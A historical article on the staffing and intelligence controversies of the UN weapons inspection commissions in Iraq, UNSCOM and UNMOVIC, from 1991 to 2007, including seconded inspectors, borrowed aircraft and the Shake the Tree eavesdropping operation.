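# Staffing the UN weapons inspections in Iraq: UNSCOM, UNMOVIC and the intelligence controversy

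## The two UN inspection commissions for Iraq, 1991 to 2007

Between 1991 and 2007 the United Nations ran two successive commissions to rid Iraq of its weapons of mass destruction and stop it from rebuilding them. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, weeks after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait. UNSCOM worked in Iraq until December 1998. A year later the Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and left in March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, chaired UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997, and Richard Butler, an Australian diplomat, chaired it from July 1997 to June 1999. Hans Blix, a Swede who had earlier headed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), chaired UNMOVIC from March 2000 to June 2003.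 His deputy, Demetrius Perricos, then served as acting chairman until the Council closed the commission in 2007.

The two commissions had much the same job but recruited for it differently. Most of UNSCOM's inspectors were on secondment, meaning that their governments lent them to the commission and kept paying their salaries. A missile engineer from a national defence laboratory might inspect Iraqi factories for a few weeks before returning to the laboratory. UNMOVIC hired nearly all its staff as international civil servants, who owe loyalty only to the organisation they work for while in post, whatever their nationality. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments and forbids governments to try to influence them. The Security Council wrote this status into UNMOVIC's founding resolution within a year of press reports that US intelligence had used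 its access to UNSCOM to eavesdrop on Iraq.

### Resolution 687 and the tie to sanctions

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire and Iraq's disarmament obligations. The Council adopted it on 3 April 1991 by 12 votes to 1, with Cuba against and Ecuador and Yemen abstaining. Iraq had to accept unconditionally the destruction or removal of all its chemical and biological weapons, its stocks of agents, the plants and laboratories that made them, and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to give up any nuclear weapons work, hand over its weapon-usable nuclear material, and promise never to acquire any of this again. It had fifteen days to declare what it held and where. Inspectors would start from that declaration, but UNSCOM could add any site it chose.

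The Council split the work by type of weapon. UNSCOM took chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA, which already inspected nuclear sites around the world under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had to assist the IAEA and could choose extra sites for it to visit. One practical reason for creating a new body was that no international system of on-site inspection existed in 1991 for any of UNSCOM's three fields, a gap noted in the inspectors' own history, UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007). UNSCOM therefore had to develop its procedures while carrying out inspections.

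The resolution also gave Iraq an incentive to disarm. In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq. Under paragraph 22 of Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, which in practice meant oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a scheme to compensate victims of the invasion and had agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The inspectors' reports therefore bore directly on whether Iraq could sell its oil. But the inspectors could not lift the ban, and each of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto the decision. UNMOVIC's history suggests that Iraq's leaders came to believe the sanctions would stay in place however much they cooperated.

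### Why the Secretary-General did not direct UNSCOM

UNSCOM was a subsidiary organ of the Security Council, meaning a body set up to do part of the Council's work and answerable to it. Most UN staff belong to the Secretariat, which the Secretary-General runs. After consulting governments, the Secretary-General appointed UNSCOM's 21 members, including Ekéus and his American deputy, Robert Gallucci. But the executive chairman, acting under the Council's resolutions, decided where UNSCOM inspected and what it concluded.

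In practice the Council gave the chairman a good deal of freedom. It set broad guidelines and let UNSCOM carry them out as it saw fit, according to a policy forum report from the Washington Institute, an American think tank. It also kept UNSCOM's finances independent by never sending its funding to the General Assembly, where all UN members settle the ordinary budget. Iraq was supposed to pay for the commission. Until Iraq began selling oil under UN control at the end of 1996, UNSCOM relied on frozen Iraqi assets and contributions from governments.

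### Inspections and concealment, 1991 to 1997

Iraq accepted Resolution 687 on 6 April 1991. Twelve days later it declared some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles but denied having a biological weapons programme, according to the UN's chronology of UNSCOM's work. The IAEA sent its first nuclear team in May, and UNSCOM began its first chemical inspection on 9 June. Later that month Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors tried to stop vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. In September inspectors found documents on Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon and refused to hand them back, and Iraqi officials kept the team in a car park for four days.

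In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had hidden missiles and chemical weapons from the inspectors and had destroyed most of them itself the previous summer. UNMOVIC later gave the figures as 92 missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions. Because Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, inspectors had to work out from fragments and paperwork how many had existed and whether any were left, a problem that lasted throughout the inspections. UNMOVIC's history treats this unilateral destruction as a major cause of delay across all the weapons programmes.

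Iraq did not accept ongoing monitoring and verification, the long-term checks meant to stop it from rebuilding banned weapons, until November 1993. UNSCOM opened a monitoring centre in Baghdad in 1994 and installed cameras at industrial sites, while its specialists gathered evidence that Iraq had made biological weapons. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme but denied putting any agent into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration, conceded that it had put biological agents into weapons, and gave the inspectors a large number of documents from a chicken farm, where it claimed Kamel had hidden them. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al-Hakam, the main biological weapons plant.

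After the defection, UNSCOM put more effort into finding out how Iraq hid things. In March 1997 a special team inspected 17 sites, most of them belonging to the Special Republican Guard and the intelligence and security services. These sites were central to the Iraqi state, and Iraqi resistance hardened. UNSCOM had still achieved a lot by the end. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a Congressional Research Service report, credited the inspectors with destroying 38,500 munitions, 480,000 litres of chemical agent and 1.8 million litres of the chemicals used to make it. They had accounted for all but two of the roughly 130 Scud missiles left after the war. About 31,600 chemical munitions remained unexplained, and much about the biological programme was still unknown.

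### The breakdown of 1998

In the autumn of 1997 Iraq expelled UNSCOM inspectors for the first time, but only the Americans. At the end of October its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told the Council that Iraq would no longer deal with Americans working for UNSCOM. On 13 November Iraq ordered them to leave immediately, and Butler temporarily withdrew most of the other inspectors. The inspectors returned later that month after intensive diplomacy. In February 1998 the Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, travelled to Baghdad and reached an agreement on access to eight presidential sites that Iraq had declared off limits. UNSCOM had made its first entry to all eight by 4 April.

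The calm lasted until August, when Aziz told Butler that he must certify to the Council that Iraq had met its disarmament obligations. Butler replied that he could not, and Aziz broke off the talks. On 5 August Iraq halted cooperation with the inspectors. According to the United Nations chronology for those months, Iraq would resume cooperation only if the oil embargo ended, UNSCOM was reorganised, and the commission moved to Geneva or Vienna. In the meantime, Iraq would allow monitoring on its own terms.

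In September the Council offered a "comprehensive review" of Iraq's compliance if Iraq resumed full cooperation. Iraq learned that the review would not automatically end sanctions, and on 31 October it stopped all dealings with UNSCOM, including monitoring, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology of main events. By 11 November the staff were in Bahrain. Butler told reporters at the United Nations' *UNSCOM Briefing* (1998) that they could be back in Baghdad within 24 hours. As the United States and Britain prepared to strike, Iraq promised full cooperation on 14 November, and the inspectors returned four days later.

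On 15 December, UNSCOM and the IAEA gave the Council conflicting reports on whether Iraq was keeping its promise. The IAEA said it had received enough cooperation to do its work. Butler reported that Iraq had withheld documents, blocked some inspections and found new ways to obstruct others. The Arms Control Today article *UNSCOM Future Unceartain After Strikes on Iraq* reports that Washington and London had issued the order to attack on 13 December, two days before Butler delivered his report, because they expected it to be negative. Press reports soon alleged that Butler had worked with the Americans on the timing and content of his findings. He denied it and said the report rested on the work of UNSCOM's experts.

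Overnight the acting US ambassador to the UN telephoned Annan to say Washington was asking American personnel to leave Iraq. Butler was advised to withdraw his staff and ordered them out. According to a correction in the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing of Office of Spokesman for Secretary-General* (1998), he informed Annan rather than consulting him. Butler had authority over UNSCOM's inspectors, who left by air and road, while Annan had authority over the UN's humanitarian staff and kept them in Baghdad that day.

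The bombing, which the United States and Britain called Operation Desert Fox, lasted 70 hours, from 16 to 19 December, and hit more than 100 targets. Russia and China declared the strikes illegal. Iraq announced that UNSCOM's mission was over and that UN inspectors would never return.

Butler withdrew the inspectors in December 1998, and Iraq then refused to let them back in. Many news reports later claimed wrongly that Iraq had expelled them. FAIR, an American media watchdog, found the error seven times in the *New York Times* before the paper printed a correction in February 2000, and also found it in the *Washington Post*, *Newsweek*, *USA Today* and others.

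### Resolution 1284 and the years without inspectors

In 1999 UNSCOM existed in name only. The spying disclosures in January damaged its remaining standing, and the Council asked a panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to work out what should follow. Butler stepped down on 30 June. Scoblic (1999) observed in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* that by then Iraq's refusal to disarm and a widening rift within the Council had brought the commission to its apparent end.

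The rift was about sanctions as much as inspections. France and Russia wanted to lift the embargo, while the United States and Britain wanted Iraq to finish disarming first. The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* describes the resolution as a compromise. It passed on 17 December 1999 with 11 votes in favour and none against, but China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained. The United Nations press release *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) gives their reasons. France found the criteria for suspending sanctions ambiguous. Russia said that allowing the resolution to pass did not oblige it to accept the use of force to enforce it. Malaysia regretted that the Council had not heard Iraq first. China's representative said that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authorisation, and that the Council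 must have absolute control over UNSCOM's successor.

UNMOVIC inherited UNSCOM's tasks, archives and rights of access, and the IAEA kept the nuclear work. UNMOVIC would run a reinforced monitoring system and settle the remaining disarmament questions. If UNMOVIC and the IAEA both reported that Iraq had cooperated in all respects for 120 days, the Council would suspend sanctions for 120 days at a time. The suspension would end if either body reported that cooperation had stopped. This gave Iraq a nearer and more definite reward than Resolution 687 had, although sanctions would only be suspended and the Council still had to agree on the details.

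UNMOVIC, like UNSCOM, was a subsidiary organ of the Council, but the Council supervised it more closely. The Council had to approve the chairman, his organisational plan and his work programme, and he had to report every three months after consulting a College of Commissioners, an advisory board of outside experts. The Washington Institute report complained that the emphasis had shifted from controlling Iraq to supervising the chairman, and predicted that UNMOVIC could succeed in the field only with the Council's political support.

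This could not be tested in the field for nearly three years. Baghdad had rejected the resolution by the day of the vote, according to *UN Council Adopts Critical Resolution on Iraq* (1999), a Reuters report in the New York Times. Blix took office in March 2000 and used the time to recruit and train staff who could not yet go to Iraq. Inspections resumed just under four years after Butler withdrew the inspectors.

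### Return, invasion and closure

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made the United States less willing to tolerate that gap. In September 2002 President George W. Bush took the case against Iraq to the UN, and in October Congress authorised the use of force. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm and removed the special procedures that Annan had negotiated for the presidential sites.

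Inspectors resumed work on 27 November 2002. On 7 December Iraq submitted a 12,000-page declaration in which, by Squassoni's account, it mostly recycled old material and maintained that it had no banned weapons left. UNMOVIC and the IAEA together carried out some 750 inspections at 550 sites in sixteen weeks. By the end of February UNMOVIC had more than 200 people in the country and a second office in the northern city of Mosul. Blix and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, generally reported that Iraq gave inspectors prompt access but did little to resolve the old questions. Critics of inspections took this as a sign of concealment, but a government with no weapons left would also have had trouble proving it, especially one that had destroyed weapons in secret in 1991. The inspectors had found no working weapons of mass destruction, and a majority of the Council was not persuaded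 that force was necessary.

The inspectors left on 18 March 2003, and US and British forces attacked the next day. Washington did not ask UNMOVIC to help verify what its troops might find. Blix's contract ended in June. Under Perricos, the commission maintained its list of trained inspectors and continued to run courses for them, but none of them returned to Iraq. Its remaining staff wrote a history of the Iraqi programmes. They concluded that Iraq had shut down its hidden missile projects of the early 1990s once UN monitoring was running, and had resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were there. The inspectors were judging their own work, but they drew on years of access to Iraqi sites, documents and officials. The Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007, two days after Perricos signed the foreword to the history.

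## How UNSCOM borrowed its staff and equipment from governments

UNSCOM's seconded inspectors worked at governments' expense. Specialists who work for an international body on these terms are usually called cost-free experts, though the UN also uses the term "gratis personnel". UNSCOM also borrowed most of its equipment from governments, including the aircraft that carried its teams into Iraq.

### From a government's payroll to Iraq and back

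UNSCOM began recruitment by asking a supporting government for staff. Ewen Buchanan, UNSCOM's spokesman, recalled in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (2001) that in 1995 the commission asked the British Foreign Office to find a replacement for his predecessor. Buchanan had already left the Foreign Office, but a colleague there offered him the job and told him the office would pay him. He started in September 1995 and stayed until UNSCOM was dissolved in December 1999.

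UNSCOM needed experienced weapons specialists, and national defence laboratories often lent them, according to *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996) by Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector. *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery*, a Los Angeles Times article from the summer of 1992, described a wider mix that included German army sappers who had spent their careers disposing of Nazi-era chemical weapons, Soviet and American specialists who had checked compliance with nuclear arms treaties, and communications technicians from as far away as New Zealand. David Kay, an American who had led three of the early nuclear inspections, told the newspaper that nobody could take apart a weapons research facility without having worked in one or knowing how to build one. He acknowledged that intelligence agencies had lent some of the technicians, but insisted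 that none had spied on Iraq.

Analysts in New York planned each mission and gave the team a specific task, such as listing all of a factory's equipment that could serve either civilian or weapons production. The executive chairman chose the chief inspector, who led the team in the field. He chose headquarters staff to lead disarmament inspections where he could, and appointed outsiders to lead the resident monitoring teams. Teams ranged from three people to more than fifty. Besides weapons specialists, they included an operations officer, a photographer, a report coordinator, an interpreter and translators.

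UNSCOM sometimes chose inspectors by nationality. In July 1992 Iraq refused to let two American-led teams into the Agriculture Ministry in Baghdad. Ekéus got inspectors inside by sending a team of Germans, Swiss, Swedes and Finns, whose countries had not fought in the Gulf War. Members of Congress and some officials in Washington criticised him for it.

A British soldier on an UNSCOM team stayed on the British Army's payroll, and the UN added about $100 a day for hotels and other local costs. The UN also gave each inspector a blue certificate to use in Iraq in place of a national passport. Tucker explains that during a mission, inspectors had the privileges and immunities of international civil servants and were instructed not to seek or accept orders from any government. Formally, an inspector on loan had much the same duty of independence as a UN employee, but still depended on a government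 for pay and a job to return to.

Team members met in Manama, Bahrain, to get used to the climate and plan the mission. Chief inspectors had three days of formal training there and other inspectors had none, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of the commission's history that compares the two bodies. Tucker says that whole teams trained in Bahrain, but he seems to mean this orientation and planning. Some missions required more preparation. UNSCOM's largest inspection up to that time, a month-long search for buried missiles in autumn 1993, followed "intensive training", according to the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993).

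A German military transport then flew the team to Habbaniyah air base, about 70 kilometres west of Baghdad, and a bus took them into the city. The chief inspector presented the team's credentials to Iraqi officials and explained the purpose of the visit. For about two weeks the inspectors travelled to sites with Iraqi escorts, who filmed them. After a final meeting with the Iraqis, they flew back to Bahrain, were debriefed and wrote their report. The team then disbanded and its members returned to their employers.

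### Who filled the posts

Besides these visiting teams, UNSCOM had longer-term staff, most of them also on loan, for 3 to 12 months. The United Nations' *Fifth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993) gives the fullest breakdown of these staff, for June 1993.

| Office | Posts | Filled by governments | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 32 | 14 | 12 weapons experts |
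| Bahrain | 25 | 14 | 13 transport aircraft crew |
| Baghdad | 83 | 69 | 30 helicopter crew |
| Total | 140 | 97 | |

Ekéus put the number of posts on UNSCOM's own budget at 50, seven more than the table implies, probably because he included the seven IAEA staff whom the commission also paid. Buchanan recalled that the UN paid only support staff such as secretaries and travel clerks, but the 1993 figures show about twenty professionals on the budget as well, many in administration and logistics. Fourteen people were on loan in New York, the same as the number of weapons experts and aerial photography advisers there, which suggests that governments paid every weapons expert at headquarters.

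The same report lists 33 countries that had provided people, equipment or services, including China, Russia and Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s. The list does not separate people from equipment or give numbers for each country. Tucker names ten countries as the main suppliers of experts: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, New Zealand, Russia, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 900 specialists from more than 35 nations had taken part by the summer of 1992. The UN would not disclose their backgrounds, saying secrecy protected the inspectors and their families. Kay thought the policy did more harm than good because it seemed to confirm Iraq's suspicions about who the inspectors were.

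### Why UNSCOM did not hire its own inspectors

Many members of the Security Council, and the inspectors, expected the job to take no more than about a year. It also had to start at once, and the first team was in Iraq within two months of UNSCOM's creation. Recruiting and training a permanent staff would have taken much of the time expected for the whole operation.

UNSCOM also had no reliable income, because Iraq was supposed to pay but contributed nothing, and it rejected two resolutions that would have let it sell oil to cover the cost. In his first report, in October 1991, Ekéus wrote that the commission was still "without a formally approved budget". It also had no guaranteed funds and could offer people only short-term posts. Ekéus (1991), in *Letter dated 4 December 1991 from the Executive Chairman*, reported that none of these problems had been resolved. Donations of about $2.7 million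 from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had kept the commission running that autumn.

In 1992 the Council asked governments to hand over Iraqi assets they had frozen. The United States transferred about $200 million to the UN, and UNSCOM received roughly $60 million of it, by Buchanan's account. This paid for airfares, support staff and office running costs. But funding was irregular, and in December 1993 UNSCOM had about $1 million left, enough to last until mid-January. Buchanan remembered Ekéus complaining that he had been told he would only have to run the organisation, but then spent much of his time raising money for it.

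Under these conditions UNSCOM could hardly have offered anyone a long-term job. Governments already employed the experts it needed, and borrowing one cost UNSCOM little more than an airfare and a daily allowance.

### Aircraft, images and laboratories

UNSCOM relied on governments for equipment as heavily as for people. Buchanan listed protective suits and gas masks from France, computers from Britain, laboratory equipment from the United States and helicopters from Germany. Of the contributions given a value in UN reports, Germany's was the most expensive. Germany valued its support at close to $30 million by the end of 1993, most of it for aircraft and crews, and regarded about $17.5 million of that as an advance to be repaid. By comparison, UNSCOM's entire cash spending since 1991 came to about $56 million. Before German aircraft arrived in August 1991, the UN flew its teams on a leased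 Romanian airliner that Tucker calls barely airworthy.

The United States supplied the overhead pictures, some from spy satellites, that inspectors used to decide where to go. In June 1991, while Iraq was keeping Kay's team out of one military site, a US satellite photographed large discs being moved from there to a camp about six miles away. Within hours Washington had sent Kay a coded message through UNSCOM's base in Bahrain. His team went to the camp and photographed the discs, which were parts of calutrons. According to Tucker, information from a human source had helped American analysts work out what the objects in the satellite images were.

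The sharpness of American satellite pictures was secret, so American officials could show them to the chairman's office and to chief inspectors, but UNSCOM's analysts could not keep copies to study. The pictures also did not always arrive in time. The United States therefore lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, which began flying over Iraq from Saudi Arabia in September 1991. Before each flight UNSCOM told the US government which places it wanted photographed, so Washington knew in advance where UNSCOM was looking. Afterwards UNSCOM's analysts received the developed film to keep, which gave them an archive they could search. The aircraft had flown 186 missions by 10 December 1993.

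That archive gradually made UNSCOM less reliant on outside leads. Its Information Assessment Unit in New York compared the film with inspection reports and with information from governments and from companies that had supplied Iraq. Buchanan said the commission avoided the word "intelligence" in the unit's name because it implied illegitimate methods. Tucker writes that by 1996 the unit itself was choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections.

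UNSCOM also borrowed equipment for particular missions. In September 1993 a German helicopter carried French gamma-radiation sensors over nuclear sites, after Iraq delayed the flights by objecting to the sensors' installation. For the missile search that autumn, helicopters carried specially designed radar to search for underground stores. UNSCOM also depended on outside teams and laboratories to take and analyse samples. Borrowing gave UNSCOM equipment it could not have afforded, but made its plans depend on what governments were able and willing to lend.

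### What oil money changed in 1996

Once Iraq began selling oil under UN control, UNSCOM received 0.8 per cent of the proceeds. According to Buchanan, the UN arrived at this share because Iraq could at first sell about $2 billion of oil every six months, and UNSCOM's cash costs over the same period were $15 million to $16 million. The Council later raised the limit on sales without reducing UNSCOM's share, and the commission began to take in much more than it spent.

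UNSCOM could now pay for services that governments had previously lent, such as aircraft, and Ekéus no longer had to spend his time asking for donations. At the time, Germany was preparing to withdraw its aircrews after five years, and Argentina and Chile were due to take over the flying in the autumn of 1996.

Even with the money, governments still employed the inspectors and seconded them to UNSCOM. Buchanan remained on British pay until UNSCOM closed. Lack of money had been a good reason to borrow staff in 1991 but was a weak one by 1997, though the shortage of skills was still a reason. UNMOVIC pointed out that only a few states had people with direct experience of producing chemical or biological agents in bulk and putting them into weapons. UNSCOM would have had to recruit from those states whatever contract it offered. The U-2 also remained American, and in October 1997 Iraq refused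 to let it operate.

### The costs of turnover

UNMOVIC's staff saw advantages in the arrangement. Many countries had offered their best experts, especially in the early years, and UNSCOM had paid nothing for them. UNSCOM also kept a small core of long-term staff and called back inspectors who had proved exceptional.

As the inspections dragged on, governments became more inclined to offer less experienced people. UNSCOM also could not always get the same inspectors back for a follow-up visit, since their employers might need them elsewhere. New inspectors spent much of their time learning about the sites, the disputed questions and the Iraqi officials. Experience mattered because the evidence was often a small technical detail. Tucker argues that only people who understood both the production process and the history of Iraq's programmes were likely to notice such details, which made inspectors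 who had served on several missions especially valuable.

The small headquarters staff could not fully make up for this. The same experts prepared inspections and assessed the results, and after 1994 they had little time for deeper analysis. UNMOVIC's staff had some interest in finding fault with the recruitment system that theirs had replaced. But UNMOVIC had kept perhaps a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff, who had experienced the problem themselves, and Tucker had stressed the value of repeat service in 1996, before UNMOVIC existed.

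UNSCOM had no full-time biologist until 1994, three years into its search for biological weapons, according to Charles Duelfer, its deputy chairman at the time. The June 1993 staff list mentions biological experts, but groups them with chemical, missile and nuclear specialists without giving a number for each. In the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000), he attributed the lack of a biologist to UNSCOM's own priorities rather than to governments. He said the commission had concentrated on missiles and chemical weapons because Iraq obviously had them.

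### The American deputy chairman

Duelfer's post was the most senior that UNSCOM filled by secondment from Washington, and an American held it throughout the commission's life. The United Nations' *Secretary-General appoints Heads of Special Commission* (1991) dates Gallucci's appointment to 22 April 1991. He stayed about six months, by Duelfer's account, and then two other Americans, Pierce Corden and a former ambassador to Algeria named Newlin, filled the post temporarily.

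Duelfer was a civil servant in the State Department's political-military bureau, where he worked on arms control and defence trade. He had also run the department's task force during the Gulf War. By 1993 Gallucci headed the bureau. The US government proposed Duelfer and a few others, and Ekéus interviewed and chose him. Duelfer started in October 1993 and stayed until UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM.

Duelfer said that people had regarded the deputy's job as an American position from the start, though he mentioned no rule reserving it for an American. He thought this logical because the United States had played the leading part in the war, had the most resources and knew more about Iraq than anyone else. The post did not put Duelfer in charge of the staff, who dealt directly with Ekéus and did not have to report through his deputy.

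Duelfer was valuable to Ekéus in large part because he knew Washington. He could put the chairman in touch with the right officials and explain what parts of the US government really wanted when they sent messages. The US government refused to talk to the Iraqis, so they treated Duelfer as a senior American they could talk to regularly, although he had no authority to represent Washington. When asked whether the "we" in one of his stories meant the Americans or UNSCOM, he said he had "a divided mind on this", then explained that the interview in question had been UNSCOM's.

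Other governments objected more as agreement in the Council weakened. In 1997 Iraq complained that "Anglo-Saxons" dominated the commission. Butler (1997) reported in *Emergency session of the United Nations Special Commission* that UNSCOM's members, known as commissioners, met on 21 November to discuss, at the Council's request, how to make the work more effective. Duelfer recalled that the Russian commissioner, who was supposed to be acting in a personal capacity, proposed five deputies, one for each permanent member of the Council. The proposal failed, and Duelfer remained the only deputy.

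## What is known about intelligence gathering through UNSCOM

UNSCOM could not have done its job without gathering intelligence. Jacobs, a Canadian who had led some of its inspections, argued in *UNSCOM: A United Nations Intelligence Organization* (1999) that UNSCOM's cameras, interviews and samples were all ways of collecting intelligence, as Canadian military manuals define it. The dispute that broke out in 1999 was about whether governments had also used UNSCOM's access to collect intelligence for themselves, and how much UNSCOM's leaders knew.

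Press reports and later retellings often treat separate operations as one. In an operation code-named Shake the Tree, which UNSCOM's leaders approved, inspectors recorded the radio traffic of the Iraqi units that hid weapons. In another, US technicians reportedly hid antennas in the relay stations that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, without telling either chairman. Governments also questioned inspectors after their missions and had access to UNSCOM's aerial photographs. Newspapers reported that British and American intelligence officers had served on the teams.

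### Inspectors who reported to their own governments

Each inspector signed a contract that forbade taking instructions from a government or passing on information without UNSCOM's permission. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekéus said that a government wanting information had to ask him. He might then release an inspection report after removing sensitive details, such as the names of foreign companies that had sold equipment to Iraq. Members of the US Congress wanted those names published. In an earlier interview, Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998), he said he shared UNSCOM's findings about a supplier only with that supplier's government.

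Some inspectors ignored the rule from the start. During one of the first confrontations of 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. Ekéus told Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter, that he had "reacted very strongly against that, and we stopped it".

Ekéus and Duelfer disagreed about how well inspectors followed the rule after that. Ekéus thought some might have talked a little about their experience but most had kept their promise. When the Yale-UN Oral History Project asked Duelfer how much information had gone back to governments through their nationals, he answered, "Frankly, a lot." He was sure that many inspectors had described their work when they got home. His answer is somewhat more credible because it reflected badly on an organisation he had helped to run. On 7 January 1999, a senior US official told six invited reporters that Americans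 on the teams had worked only for UNSCOM, but that Washington had of course debriefed them afterwards.

Some information left UNSCOM with permission. Duelfer pointed out, for example, that Russian specialists had to see an Iraqi engine if UNSCOM wanted them to assess it. Other exchanges were harder to classify, such as those at Gateway, an office in Bahrain run by the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Gateway gave teams maps, cameras and secure rooms in which to plan surprise inspections. UNSCOM did not control the office and let each chief inspector decide whether to use it. Inspectors often talked to its staff again on their way out of Iraq. Duelfer called this "a murky area" and assumed that the four governments had learned something from it.

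### Photographs taken for UNSCOM

The United States had access to the photographs its U-2 aircraft took for UNSCOM, since Americans flew the plane and handed over the film already developed. Ekéus stressed that the pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command, because otherwise, he said, Iraq could have treated a pilot it shot down as an American spy. The flights cost the United States about $7 million a year, by Duelfer's estimate, and UNSCOM paid nothing. UNSCOM could request a picture of a particular place over a secure telephone line to the State Department.

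Ekéus's office told Iraq about each of these flights a couple of days ahead, giving the entry point and a 14-hour window but not the places the plane would photograph. The Clinton administration also confirmed the photography in January 1999 and, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, argued that UN resolutions explicitly called for governments to help UNSCOM with intelligence. The photographs served UNSCOM's mandate, but they also gave Washington a regular supply of pictures of Iraq from flights made in the UN's name.

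According to Duelfer, UNSCOM's contacts with Israel began with a meeting in a small New York hotel in March 1994. Israeli experts then met UNSCOM's specialists to discuss Iraq's Scud missiles and explained how the Iraqi government and its security services were organised. Lippman and Gellman (1999), in the Washington Post article *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, reported that recordings of Iraqi radio traffic went to Israel for decoding. Some accounts add that Israel analysed UNSCOM's images, but neither Duelfer nor the Post article mentions photographs.

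### Shake the Tree

After Hussein Kamel's defection in August 1995, UNSCOM set out to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. It found that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam Hussein, also ran the concealment. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for information about hidden weapons would also hear Saddam's bodyguards.

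Ekéus also had reason to listen because Iraq was already spying on UNSCOM. When he went to Jordan to interview Kamel, he brought an UNSCOM translator from Syria. Kamel demanded that the man leave the room, then explained that Iraq had been paying a Syrian translator at UNSCOM. Duelfer investigated and was not sure that this translator was the man Iraq had paid, but later evidence convinced him that Iraq had paid someone else on the UN payroll. Ekéus said that he decided to counter Iraqi eavesdropping by "listening to what they were saying".

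Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine officer, had the idea of carrying radio scanners into Iraq. On a trip to Israel in 1995, he asked Israeli intelligence to supply commercially available scanners and recorders. Ekéus approved what he called "special collection missions", which began in January 1996. Duelfer recalled that UNSCOM had planned its first inspection aimed at Iraqi concealment for November 1995 but cancelled it because Washington had not provided the help it had promised. The inspection went ahead in March 1996.

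Inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks as they drove between sites, because the low-powered VHF radio they were intercepting does not carry far. They worked out which frequencies the security units used, and recorded warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide material. But the traffic was encrypted, so couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding and translation. By the time UNSCOM could read a message, the inspection was over. According to officials who spoke to Lippman and Gellman, the recordings were still useful for understanding Iraq's methods of concealment.

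UNSCOM did not always receive even these late results. In September 1996 Ekéus met John Deutch, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and gave him a written complaint, which Gellman (1999) quoted in the Post of 6 January. Ekéus wrote that UNSCOM had carried out three special collection missions since January 1996 but had so far been "denied access to the data" from them. The memo is the best piece of evidence about Shake the Tree, because Ekéus wrote it at the time and had no reason then to defend himself in public. It shows that he knew about the eavesdropping and regarded it as UNSCOM's own work. It also suggests that American agencies had the recordings while UNSCOM did not. In 2000 Ekéus said that the operation had been multinational and not led by the United States. Even if that was so, his complaint indicates that the Americans controlled much of what it produced.

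By the end of 1997 Butler, by then chairman, and his colleagues feared for the inspectors' lives if Iraq found the scanners. The British were also tired of reviewing thousands of hours of recordings, 99 per cent of them useless, according to TIME. In March 1998 the United States took over. Officers of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, entered Baghdad as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic listening devices hidden in ordinary-looking objects. The devices sent their recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications, which decoded and translated the messages at its headquarters in Maryland.

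Ritter gave a different reason for the change, accusing Washington of pushing Britain and Israel out to gain sole control of the results. Whatever the motive, the change had that effect. The NSA chose which frequencies to follow, and only Butler and Duelfer could see what it gave UNSCOM. Ritter, who had proposed the operation, was no longer allowed to see any of it. American officials said his marriage to a Russian had raised questions, and they feared the publicity from a Justice Department inquiry into whether he had given Israel classified information. Israel's decoders had supplied complete transcripts, while the NSA supplied only partial ones. UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material.

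The Post had mentioned Shake the Tree in October 1998 but agreed to the US government's request to withhold details of how it worked. On 6 January 1999 the Post and the Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Gellman's article in the Post relied on anonymous advisers to Annan. They said Annan had convincing evidence that Washington had used the operation in its efforts to undermine the Iraqi government, and one called this a violation of UNSCOM's mandate. Some also acknowledged that Annan was trying to pressure Butler to resign, which gave them a reason to put the case strongly.

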